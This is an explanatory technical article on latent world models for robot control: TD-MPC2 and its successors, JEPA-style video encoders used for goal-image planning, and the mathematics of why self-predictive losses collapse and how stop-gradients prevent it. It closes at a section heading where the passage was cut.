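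The spread among the five value heads is the most useful warning sign in the log. Hansen and colleagues tried penalizing plans on which the heads disagreed. In an agent with 19 million weights, trained on 80 tasks, a small penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0 out of 100, and one ten times larger lowered it to 44.1. So disagreement carries information about bad plans, but all five heads learn from the same rewards, and there is no reason to expect them to disagree over a vase that doesn't affect those rewards. The paper's discussion of risks includes misspecified rewards, whose results may be hard to anticipate, and physical robots that run on a learned model without additional safety checks.

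### How well it works

The main experiments cover 104 simulated tasks: 39 from DMControl (bodies that walk, swing or balance), 50 from Meta-World, 5 from ManiSkill2 (picking up and stacking objects) and 10 from MyoSuite (a hand driven by artificial muscles). They compare TD-MPC2 with DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no world model. TD-MPC2 used the same settings for every task, whereas the original TD-MPC and SAC had settings tuned per task.

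TD-MPC2 had the best average in all four groups of tasks. The gap was widest on the hard tasks. On Pick YCB, where the arm must pick up any of 74 household objects, TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time after 14 million steps, and the other methods failed to learn the task. DreamerV3 had trouble with fine manipulation and was numerically unstable on a simulated dog whose actions are set by 38 numbers. On the easier Meta-World tasks, the methods performed about equally well. Each result averages three training runs.

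This result does not show that latent prediction is better than pixel prediction. Nearly all the tasks supplied measurements such as joint angles and object positions instead of camera images, so a decoder would have had no irrelevant visual detail to reconstruct. DreamerV3 also acts from a policy without planning at each step, which may explain some of the difference. On the 10 tasks that did use images, TD-MPC2 performed about as well as DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2, which has no world model.

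For the multitask test, Hansen and colleagues collected 545 million recorded steps from 240 single-task agents and trained one agent on 80 tasks, without any new practice. They did this at five sizes:

| Weights | Average score (0–100) | Days on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 million | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 million | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 million | 68.0 | 12 |
| 317 million | 70.6 | 33 |

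The TD-MPC2 paper interprets its scores as rising roughly with the logarithm of model size, with no levelling off yet. The last row supports this only weakly, because a model with more than six times as many weights scored only 2.6 points higher.

The TD-MPC2 paper also tests the method with parts removed or replaced, both on three of the hardest single tasks and on the 80-task set. These parts were the normalisation, the way of choosing actions, the form of the reward and value losses, and the number of value heads. Every design choice helped, and their order of importance was the same in both settings. The paper describes SimNorm as essential for stable training.

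Other methods do well without planning, though. *PWM* trains a world model on recorded data, then uses it to train a policy for each task in under ten minutes. Without searching when it acts, it earned up to 27% more reward than existing methods on an 80-task benchmark. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the TD-MPC family with MR.Q, which predicts latent states and rewards in much the same way but only to train its encoder, as SPR does.

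### Successors

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduces Newt, the largest follow-up to TD-MPC2, which was trained by trial and error on 200 tasks at once. Newt keeps TD-MPC2's self-prediction loss and adds demonstrations and a written instruction for each task. The instructions raised its average score from 0.371 to 0.438. Newt did better overall than the methods without a world model, but on Atari and two other groups of tasks it often did no better than plain imitation of the demonstrations.

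People can read the instructions, but they are an unreliable way to control Newt's behaviour. In six pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the real object and 21% of the time when it wrongly used "cube", a word from training. In picking tasks, the wrong word cut success from 10.5% to zero.

Newt can also act for a while without looking. Hansen and colleagues let it carry out plans of up to 48 steps with no new observations, 16 times the horizon it trained on, and in most of eight tasks it did nearly as well as with constant replanning. Where it failed, the predictions drifted, or a lander did not slow down at its target, or the game contained random events. (High reward is no proof of accurate prediction: Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found TD-MPC2 solving simple tasks with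 inaccurate rollouts, especially from pixels.)

Much of the 2026 work changes the planner. A robot has to finish each search before its next action is due, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) tries to search only where it helps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) replaces random sampling with gradients, which show how to adjust a plan to raise its score. *Valdi* (2026) changes the predictor, using diffusion to generate all of a plan's future latent states together. It therefore can't start its search from plans proposed by the policy prior, because the prior chooses each action from the state predicted just before it.

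*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems. *Inference Time Policy Optimization* uses TD-MPC2 as the baseline for a model that also plans at every step but predicts the explicit state, such as positions and speeds, instead of a learned embedding. An observer could read those predictions directly, but an object such as a vase would appear in them only if someone had chosen to measure it.

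## How do joint-embedding models learn from video and plan for robots?

TD-MPC2 needs a reward for every task, and its predictor needs the action that led to each frame. Most video, such as a clip of a block sliding across a table, includes no rewards or motor commands. Joint-embedding models can still learn from such video, and one of them can plan for a real robot arm after further training on a few dozen hours of robot recordings.

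Much of this work follows *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. He argued that machines should learn how the world works largely by observation, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. In his design, a perception module estimates the present state, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then scores each state's "discomfort". The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost and carries out its first action or first few, as in model predictive control. LeCun wrote that almost all of the paper's ideas had earlier sources.

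The world model in this design predicts in an abstract representation space. LeCun argues that this is necessary because nobody can compute a useful probability distribution over all possible next video frames, whereas a language model can compute one over a finite list of words (an argument he repeats in LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). He compares the abstract space to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

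The robot planners below simplify LeCun's proposal in two ways. He wanted the world model to represent several possible futures, but their models compute a single prediction for each sequence of actions. His cost module could also include hard-wired terms for danger, such as being close to a fire, and a designer could presumably add one for vases, but the planners use only the distance between a predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal picture.

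### Learning by filling in hidden patches

The first model in the family learns from still images. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) calls it I-JEPA. One version cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and trains as follows:

1. The target encoder processes the whole picture and computes an embedding for each patch.
2. The program picks four target blocks at random, each covering 15 to 20% of the picture, or roughly 38 to 51 patches.
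3. It picks one large context block, covering at least 85% of the picture, and removes every patch that also lies in a target block.
4. The trained encoder processes only the patches that remain.
5. For each target block, the predictor receives the context embeddings and the positions of the missing patches, and computes an embedding for each missing patch.
6. The loss is the squared distance between these embeddings and the ones from step 1.

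In a photograph of the robot's table, a target block might cover the gripper. The predictor must then estimate the gripper's embeddings from the visible forearm, without predicting pixel colours. The target encoder processes the full photograph before the program cuts out the blocks, so the embedding of a gripper patch can also reflect what surrounds it. According to the I-JEPA paper, this order is crucial for getting targets that capture meaning. The target encoder's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the trained encoder's weights, as in SPR without augmentation.

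Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, extended the method to video and called the result V-JEPA. A training clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels in two successive frames, which gives 1,568 patches per clip. The program hides the same areas in every frame, since the predictor could otherwise fill a gap from the frame before or after it. It uses either eight blocks that each cover 15% of the frame or two that each cover 70%. The blocks may overlap, and on average about 90% of the clip is hidden, so the encoder works from some 157 patches. The loss is

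$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{V-JEPA}} = \big\lVert\, \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}[\overline{\mathrm{enc}}(y)] \,\big\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the visible part, $y$ the hidden part, $\Delta_y$ the positions of the hidden patches, $\overline{\mathrm{enc}}$ the target encoder and sg the stop-gradient. The small 1 means that the loss adds up absolute differences instead of squares, which Bardes and colleagues found more stable.

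In this training task, the predictor receives visible patches from the first frame through the last, so it fills gaps in the clip rather than forecasting how it ends. It also receives no actions.

V-JEPA 2 uses the same task on a larger scale. Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million, more than a million hours in all, and the encoder from 300 million weights to a billion. Together with longer training and higher resolution, these changes raised average accuracy on six classification tasks by 4 points, to 88.2%. To test whether the model could look ahead, they gave the predictor the positions of a frame one second after the end of a cooking video and trained a small classifier to name the cook's next action from the outputs of the encoder and predictor. The classifier's top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the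 kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when the gap was longer than a second.

### From video to a robot arm

To plan, a model has to predict what each action would change. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, that takes actions as input. They called the combination V-JEPA 2-AC. The predictor learned from just under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a table-top robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts, and training used no rewards, task names or success labels.

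The arm's pose is seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. The encoder turns each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 embeddings with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in total. The predictor computes the next grid from the grids, poses and actions so far. One part of the loss compares this grid with the encoding of the real next frame. The other part makes the same comparison after a two-step rollout, so that the predictor also learns to work from its own output. Since the encoder is frozen, training cannot lower the loss by changing the targets, so collapse is impossible at this stage.

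A person then supplies a photograph of the goal, and the planner searches for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert \hat z_{T}(a_{1:T}) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert_1$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the grid that the predictor computes after $T$ actions. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. Assran and colleagues plotted this cost for one reaching task in which the correct move was 10 centimetres along one axis. The lowest cost lay at about 5 centimetres, in the right direction but only half as far. Replanning after every move makes such an error less harmful.

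They tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions. Octo had already trained on more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on all of Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
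| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per figure, small differences mean little. Picking up and placing a box succeeded more often than grasping one, even though it includes a grasp. But in these longer tasks the planner had extra help from three goal pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. It worked towards them for four, ten and four steps respectively.

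In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model they had further trained on Droid. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took about 4 minutes to choose one action and V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds. An 18-step pick-and-place task therefore takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos reached the goal position in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task.

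V-JEPA 2-AC also tried ten times as many candidates in its 16 seconds, so each rollout was about 150 times faster. This comparison does not isolate the extra time needed to generate pixels, because Cosmos has 7 billion weights and generates video by diffusion in its own compressed space, where the planner also measured the distance to the goal. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so better settings may exist.

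Their own model was sensitive to the position of the camera. It had to infer from the picture which way "left" was for the arm, and the robot's base was often out of view. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

### DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel

Most laboratories cannot pretrain on a million hours of video. Three smaller models, all tested mainly in simulation, get their encoders in other ways. DINO-WM freezes DINOv2, an encoder already trained on 142 million images, and trains only a predictor. *DINO-WM* (2024) shows the model planning from one starting frame towards several goal images. This kind of planner needs no new training when the goal changes, while a reward-based planner needs a new reward.

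PLDM, by Sobal and colleagues, trains the encoder and predictor together from camera frames. To prevent collapse, it adds six terms to the prediction loss. Two spread the embeddings out across different frames, two do the same over time within a recording, one keeps successive embeddings close together, and one requires that a small network can work out the action from two successive embeddings. Researchers have to choose a weight for each term. LeWorldModel also trains the encoder and predictor together but adds only one term, SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution. A later section explains both kinds of penalty.

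Maes and colleagues compared the three on Push-T, a simulated task in which a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position:

| | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | frozen, pretrained | trained from scratch | trained from scratch |
| Terms in the loss | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Loss weights to tune | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Success on Push-T | 92% | 78% | 96% |

PLDM may do better with more tuning. Maes and colleagues searched over 256 combinations of its loss weights on Push-T alone and used the result for every task, while its developers had tuned it for each task separately. The search set two of the six weights to zero, including the one on the term for working out the action, so the PLDM in this comparison had only five active terms.

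LeWorldModel has about 15 million weights, 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. It represents each frame with one embedding of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses a separate embedding for each of about 200 patches. This compact embedding lets LeWorldModel plan up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, in less than a second per plan. PLDM, which also uses a compact embedding, plans about as fast.

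LeWorldModel also came first on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose, but it was beaten on the other two tasks. In Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a door to reach a point in the next room, both PLDM and DINO-WM did better. Maes and colleagues suspect SIGReg is the cause, because the dot's position can be described with only two numbers and it is hard to spread so little variety over 192 dimensions. But they could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the predictor or the planner.

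On OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube, DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel. Maes and colleagues suggest that the three-dimensional scene makes it harder to train an encoder from scratch. When both models had equal computing time for planning, LeWorldModel did better on this task too. But the usual test is a poor measure of skill, because the cube often starts within 4 centimetres of its goal. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) found that an arm that did nothing passed 42.7% of the time. When they also required the gripper to be in the right place, the motionless arm passed 2.7% of the time.

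### One planning loop

The random search that LeWorldModel uses to plan is called the cross-entropy method, and V-JEPA 2-AC uses it too. In Push-T a command consists of two numbers, and each step of the predictor covers five commands. A plan has five such steps, or 25 commands, and therefore 50 numbers. Planning goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current frame and the goal picture into two embeddings, $z_1$ and $z_g$.
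2. The planner draws 300 plans. In the first round, each of the 50 numbers comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The predictor rolls out every plan for five steps.
4. The planner computes the squared distance from each final prediction to $z_g$.
5. It keeps the 30 plans with the smallest distances and computes a new mean and spread for each of the 50 numbers.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 with the new means and spreads, for 30 rounds in all (10 in the other tasks).
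7. The program carries out the mean of the last distribution, then takes a new frame and starts again.

In these experiments, Maes and colleagues had the program carry out all 25 commands before replanning. At the ten commands per second of the Push-T recordings, it acts for two and a half seconds without using the camera. Making a single plan takes 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predicted embeddings. A log of them would be even less informative than TD-MPC2's, because people could read only one distance for each plan.

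Step 4 decides what the robot will do. Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 192, and that for the robot at its table the goal picture gave $z_g = (1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$. Three of the plans might score as follows:

| Plan | Final prediction | Squared distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays where it is | (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.64 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.80 |
| The block stops just short of its spot, and the vase stands | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05 |
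| The block reaches its spot, and the vase falls | (1.0, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 |

The third plan wins. The fall counts against it because the goal picture shows the vase upright. With a reward for the block alone, the fall would not count. The penalty depends on how far a fallen vase shifts the embedding, an amount nobody chose. If the encoder left out the vase, the third plan would win by more.

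The leaves outside the window do less harm here than in a reconstruction loss. Even if the encoder keeps them and they look different in the goal picture, the robot's actions don't change them, so they add about the same amount to every plan's distance from the goal.

### What the models of 2026 change

LeWorldModel's search begins with random commands, most of which never lead to contact with the block. Fu and colleagues built LeWAM, which has about 17 million weights, to start the search from better commands. LeWAM trains a policy together with the encoder and the predictor. The policy learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise step by step into actions resembling the recorded ones. To plan, LeWAM alternates between the policy and the predictor, as TD-MPC2 does for some of its candidates, and then improves the plans with a few steps of gradient descent on the distance to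 the goal.

On simulated tasks with a lot of contact between robot and objects, LeWAM succeeded 89.7% of the time and LeWorldModel 28.6%. Their average success rates over all ten tasks were 93.5% and 50.9%. LeWAM also produced about 52 plans per second, compared with LeWorldModel's 1.6. Gradient descent alone does not explain LeWAM's higher success rate, because Maes and colleagues had already tried it with LeWorldModel on Push-T, where it succeeded at most 84% of the time, compared with 96% for the cross-entropy method.

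Much of the gain probably comes from imitation. LeWAM's policy averaged 86.7% success on four tasks when it acted directly, without planning. Fu and colleagues tested only the policy on physical robots, so it is not yet known whether LeWAM's planning works outside simulation. In those robot trials, the policy succeeded 30 times out of 90, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method.

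The same robot tests included V-JEPA 2.1, the 2026 successor to V-JEPA 2, which is designed to produce more detailed features for each part of the picture. LeWAM succeeded in 32 of 90 trials when it used this pretrained encoder, kept frozen, instead of its own. The two-trial difference between the encoders is too small to favour either.

Researchers have also tried these models on driving, where they found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as with DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. Existing models were either accurate but slow, or fast but not accurate enough to plan with. Compressing the patch embeddings, so that the planner handles 16 times fewer of them, recovers most of the speed. However, the planner's goal in these tests was a frame that the car's camera recorded a little later, which wouldn't be available to a car on the road.

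### Distant goals and goal pictures

All these planners get worse as the goal moves further away. Fu and colleagues measured this by taking the goal picture from later and later in a recording:

| Task | Model | 25 steps ahead | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | LeWAM | 94.7% | 60.7% | 43.3% |
| | LeWorldModel | 68.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| Cube | LeWAM | 100% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| | LeWorldModel | 100% | 0% | 4.0% |
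| Puzzle (pressing buttons in order) | LeWAM | 74.0% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| | LeWorldModel | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Assran and colleagues attribute the difficulty to prediction errors, which accumulate over a rollout, and to the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. A third problem comes from scoring plans by their distance from the goal picture. To fetch a block from the far side of the table, the arm may first have to move away from its position in that picture, which increases the distance. A planner that looks only one or two steps ahead will reject that move. This is why V-JEPA 2-AC needed pictures of the intermediate stages to pick up an object and place it.

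LeCun had already proposed a possible remedy, a hierarchy of world models in which the higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead. A high-level planner could then choose the intermediate goals that people now supply as pictures. Maes et al. and Fu et al. both name hierarchical planning as a next step for their models.

Someone still has to provide a picture of the finished task. In simulation this is easy, because researchers take it from a recording of the task being done successfully. With a real robot, a person would have to put the block in its target position, photograph it and put it back before the robot could begin. The photograph also specifies details the person may not care about, such as where the arm comes to rest, and it cannot express a rule about how to get there, such as keeping the gripper away from a vase. Assran and colleagues expect that people would rather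 state goals in words, and they suggest connecting the world model to a language model to allow this.

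## Why can the training loss collapse, and how does a stop-gradient prevent it?

An encoder that outputs the same list of numbers $c$ for every frame brings the self-prediction loss to its minimum of zero, as long as the predictor also outputs $c$ for every action:

$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(c, a_t) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 = \lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0$$

A useful encoder usually has a higher loss than a collapsed one, because the scene contains things that nobody can predict exactly. More data or a larger network would not change that. Yet SPR, EfficientZero and V-JEPA all learn useful embeddings from losses with this flaw, mainly because of how they update their weights.

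### A one-number example

Replace the camera frame with a single number $x$, the block's distance from its spot. At each step the arm closes a tenth of that distance, give or take some slipping:

$$x' = a x + \varepsilon, \qquad a = 0.9$$

Here $a$ is a constant, not an action. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight $w$, so $z = wx$, and the predictor multiplies $z$ by $p$. The prediction error is

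$$p w x - w x' = w\big[(p-a)x - \varepsilon\big]$$

Write $s^2$ for the average of $x^2$. Squaring the error and averaging gives the loss (the cross term vanishes because $x\varepsilon$ averages to zero):

$$L = w^2\big[(p-a)^2 s^2 + \sigma^2\big]$$

If training accounts for both places where $w$ appears, the prediction and the target, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2w\big[(p-a)^2 s^2 + \sigma^2\big]$$

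The bracket is never negative, so gradient descent always moves $w$ towards zero. Even with the best predictor, $p = a$, the slope is $2w\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.05, every update multiplies $w$ by 0.9, and after 50 updates about half a percent of it remains. The slipping is unpredictable, so the only way to reduce the error it causes is to shrink the embedding.

With a stop-gradient, the program treats the target $wx'$ as a fixed number when it works out how to change $w$. The slope for one example is then $2px\,(pwx - wx')$, and on average

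$$g_w = 2\,p\,w\,(p-a)\,s^2$$

The noise no longer affects the average slope. At $p = a$ that slope is zero, so $w$ stays where it is, apart from small random movements.

While the predictor is still learning, $w$ can grow or shrink. It grows if $p$ lies between 0 and $a$ and shrinks if $p$ is above $a$. The predictor's own average slope is $g_p = 2w^2(p-a)s^2$. If the predictor learns $\kappa$ times as fast as the encoder and the steps are very small, dividing one rate of change by the other shows that

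$$w^2 - \frac{p^2}{\kappa} = \text{constant}$$

Suppose training starts with $w = 0.5$ and a predictor that is too large, $p = 1.2$. If both learn at the same speed, $w$ reaches zero when $p$ has fallen only to 1.09, so the embedding collapses despite the stop-gradient. When the predictor learns faster, with $\kappa = 10$, $p$ reaches 0.9 before $w$ reaches zero, and $w$ settles at 0.43. With $\kappa = 100$, $w$ falls only to 0.49.

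### Longer embeddings

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for embeddings of any length. They consider a world with a finite number of states. Each row of a table $\Phi$ is the embedding of one state, and each of its $k$ columns is a feature. The predictor is a matrix $P$. They assume that $P$ is always the best predictor for the current $\Phi$, and that $\Phi$ changes in infinitely small steps, with the gradient through the target blocked (a semi-gradient update). Under these conditions, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes.

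The proof is short. Let $G$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi P$. Because $P$ is the best predictor, $\Phi^\top G = 0$, which means that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the features. The update of the table is $\dot\Phi = -G P^\top$. Therefore

$$\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -(\Phi^\top G)P^\top = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big) = \dot\Phi^\top\Phi + \Phi^\top\dot\Phi = 0$$

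So the features keep their lengths and the angles between them, and two features that start out different cannot become the same. Tang and colleagues checked this on 100 random environments, starting with two features at right angles. When they let the gradient through the target, or added noise to the best predictor, the features began to line up. Large learning rates also caused some collapse.

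To find out which features the model learns, they added three assumptions. The features start at right angles with length one, the data include every state equally often, and the transition matrix $T$ is symmetric, so that going from one state to another is as likely as going back. Training then never lowers the quantity

$$f(\Phi) = \mathrm{Tr}\Big[\big(\Phi^\top T\,\Phi\big)^\top\big(\Phi^\top T\,\Phi\big)\Big]$$

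which is largest when the features span the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $T$, those whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. An eigenvector here gives each state a number whose expected value one step later is $\lambda$ times its present value, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The position of a block that rarely moves has a $\lambda$ near 1. Leaves that flutter at random have one near 0, so the model would tend to drop them.

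However, the leading eigenvector of any transition matrix assigns the same number to every state, because a constant feature is perfectly predictable. One feature can therefore carry no information about the state, and if the model has only one feature, all states can get the same embedding while $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant. The theorem prevents features from merging, so with two or more features, the embeddings must still distinguish some states.

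Training may also fail to reach the leading eigenvectors. In a two-state example from Tang and colleagues, it can stall at a point where the best predictor outputs zero. Symmetry is also a strange assumption for a robot's table, because a fallen vase would have to be as likely to stand up again as a standing one is to fall. Without symmetry, $f$ can decrease, although it still rose a good deal overall in their random environments.

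This analysis averages over the policy's actions, but planning requires predicting what each action would change. In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the model a separate predictor for each action and showed that the features still cannot merge. To work out which features the model learns, they also assumed that the policy picks all actions equally often, that each action's transition matrix is symmetric, and that these matrices have the same eigenvectors. They call such assumptions "quite strong and impractical" but think the results are still a useful guide.

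Without actions, the model ranks features by the square of their average eigenvalue. With actions, it ranks them by the average of the squares:

$$\mathrm{mean}(\lambda_a^2) = \big(\mathrm{mean}\,\lambda_a\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\lambda_a)$$

Suppose a gripper has two commands. "Wait" keeps it in its current state, open or closed, 95% of the time, and "toggle" switches it 95% of the time. The feature that is +1 for open and −1 for closed has an eigenvalue of 0.9 under "wait" and −0.9 under "toggle". A model without the command as input cannot predict the gripper at all, so the feature scores 0, but it scores 0.81 for a model with the command as input. A feature with an eigenvalue of 0.5 under both commands scores 0.25 for either model. If there were room for only one of these features, the model without the command would keep the second, and the model with the command would keep the gripper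 feature.

In grid worlds and simple control tasks, Khetarpal and colleagues found that the action-conditioned loss gave better results overall.

### The predictor, the stop-gradient and the moving average

According to the theory, the predictor has to keep up with the encoder. Much of the experimental evidence comes from two image-recognition methods. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which makes two altered copies of a photograph and predicts the embedding of one from the other. Its target encoder is a slowly updated moving average of the trained encoder. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which removes the moving average. EfficientZero took its consistency loss from SimSiam.

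Both groups then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, where guessing is right 0.1% of the time:

| Version | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| No predictor | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gradient allowed through the target | not tested | 0.1% |
| Current encoder as target, with stop-gradient | 0.3% | 67.7% (the full method) |
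| Random target encoder, never updated | 18.8% | not tested |
| Random predictor, never updated | not tested | 1.5% |

(BYOL trained for three times as many passes over the data, so the two columns are not directly comparable.)

When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once and the outputs became constant. They kept the predictor and all other parts, so those parts alone do not prevent collapse.

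The stop-gradient also fails to prevent collapse without a predictor. SimSiam is trained to predict each copy from the other, so with no predictor, each embedding moves towards the other in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient. Similarly, in the one-number example, fixing $p$ at 1 gives a slope of $2w(1-a)s^2$, so training shrinks $w$ whenever $a$ is below 1.

The random, fixed predictor also failed, but Chen and He do not count this as collapse because the loss stayed high and training did not converge. They conclude that the predictor has to adapt to the embeddings. In a related experiment, *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) started BYOL with a linear predictor that returned its input unchanged. The embeddings bunched together for 10 to 20 passes over the data, then spread out again.

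The predictor's placement also matters. According to *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022), accuracy fell from 66.6% to 1% when both sides had a predictor or when the stop-gradient was on the side with the predictor.

BYOL failed without a moving average, but SimSiam did not need one. Grill and colleagues found that BYOL could also learn without one if its predictor adapted faster. It reached 66.5% with a higher learning rate for the predictor, and 52.5% with the best linear predictor recomputed for each batch of images. The moving average probably helps by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to keep up, and a faster predictor can have much the same effect. This may be why V-JEPA can learn with a moving average, and EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 can learn without one.

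A slowly updated target encoder can still collapse, because it is a moving average of the trained encoder and follows its changes. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the loss kept falling while the embeddings lost variety and accuracy dropped sharply. The target encoder had collapsed along with the trained one, and prediction became easier as both lost information. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* reports a similar phase at the start of training for JEPA-style models. The target encoder is then so close to the trained one that prediction is trivial, and the model leaves this phase only when its encoder changes faster than the moving average can follow.

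A target that never changes rules out collapse. In the experiment that gave Grill and colleagues the idea for BYOL, embeddings from a random target encoder had an accuracy of only 1.4%, but an encoder trained to predict them reached 18.8%. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking JEPA*, use a much better fixed target for video. They train an encoder to predict pixels, freeze it, and then train a second encoder to predict its embeddings. They report state-of-the-art results on video benchmarks with frozen encoders, but their method brings back pixel prediction for the first stage.

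### Is there anything that training minimises?

A stop-gradient changes the updates but not the loss, so a constant encoder still has the lowest loss. Grill and colleagues suspected that BYOL's updates do not descend any loss. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved that, for squared error and smooth networks with a linear last layer, neither the stop-gradient nor the moving-average method in general minimises any smooth function.

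The one-number example shows why. If $g_w$ and $g_p$ were the slopes of a single function, differentiating $g_w$ by $p$ would give the same result as differentiating $g_p$ by $w$. But

$$\frac{\partial g_w}{\partial p} = 2ws^2(2p-a), \qquad \frac{\partial g_p}{\partial w} = 4ws^2(p-a)$$

and these differ by $2aws^2$, which is zero only if the embedding has already collapsed or the present says nothing about the future.

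This is consistent with the result about $f$, because training can increase a quantity at every step without following its gradient. Tang and colleagues had to assume symmetric transitions and a perfect predictor to show that $f$ increases this way. Outside such special cases, no known quantity is guaranteed to improve as training goes on.

Ponce and colleagues also trained a reduced version of V-JEPA for 300,000 updates, once with each method. The loss reached its lowest value early, and the weights never settled. Accuracy at recognising actions rose at first, then levelled off with the moving average and fell late in training with the plain stop-gradient. The loss alone was therefore a poor guide to how the model was doing. The spread of the embeddings is a better check for full collapse. Chen and He scaled each SimSiam output, a vector of 2,048 numbers, to length one and measured how much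 each number varied across images. The standard deviation of each number is about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022, when the outputs are well spread, and 0 when they have collapsed.

For linear encoders and predictors, Ponce and colleagues proved that without a stop-gradient or a moving average, the encoder always shrinks to zero. With either one, the non-zero points where training can come to rest are in general asymptotically stable, meaning that training converges to such a point if it starts close enough. They did not prove that training gets that close. In 10,000 simulated runs with a single number as input, training ended at a non-zero solution 92.8% of the time with the moving average and 82.0% with the plain stop-gradient, and it collapsed in all the other runs.

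These simulations included weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. In the notation above, with half the squared error as the loss and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, a non-zero solution exists only if $a^2s^2 \ge 4\lambda$. For $s^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, $|a|$ must be at least about 0.63. The block's distance, with $a = 0.9$, can stay in the embedding, but a quantity with $a = 0.5$ disappears from it whatever the initial weights.

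*PEIRA* (2026) later linked the resting points to canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which two sets of measurements are most strongly correlated. The moving-average version has the same resting points, but *PEIRA* leaves open whether training converges to them.

### How far rewards and values help

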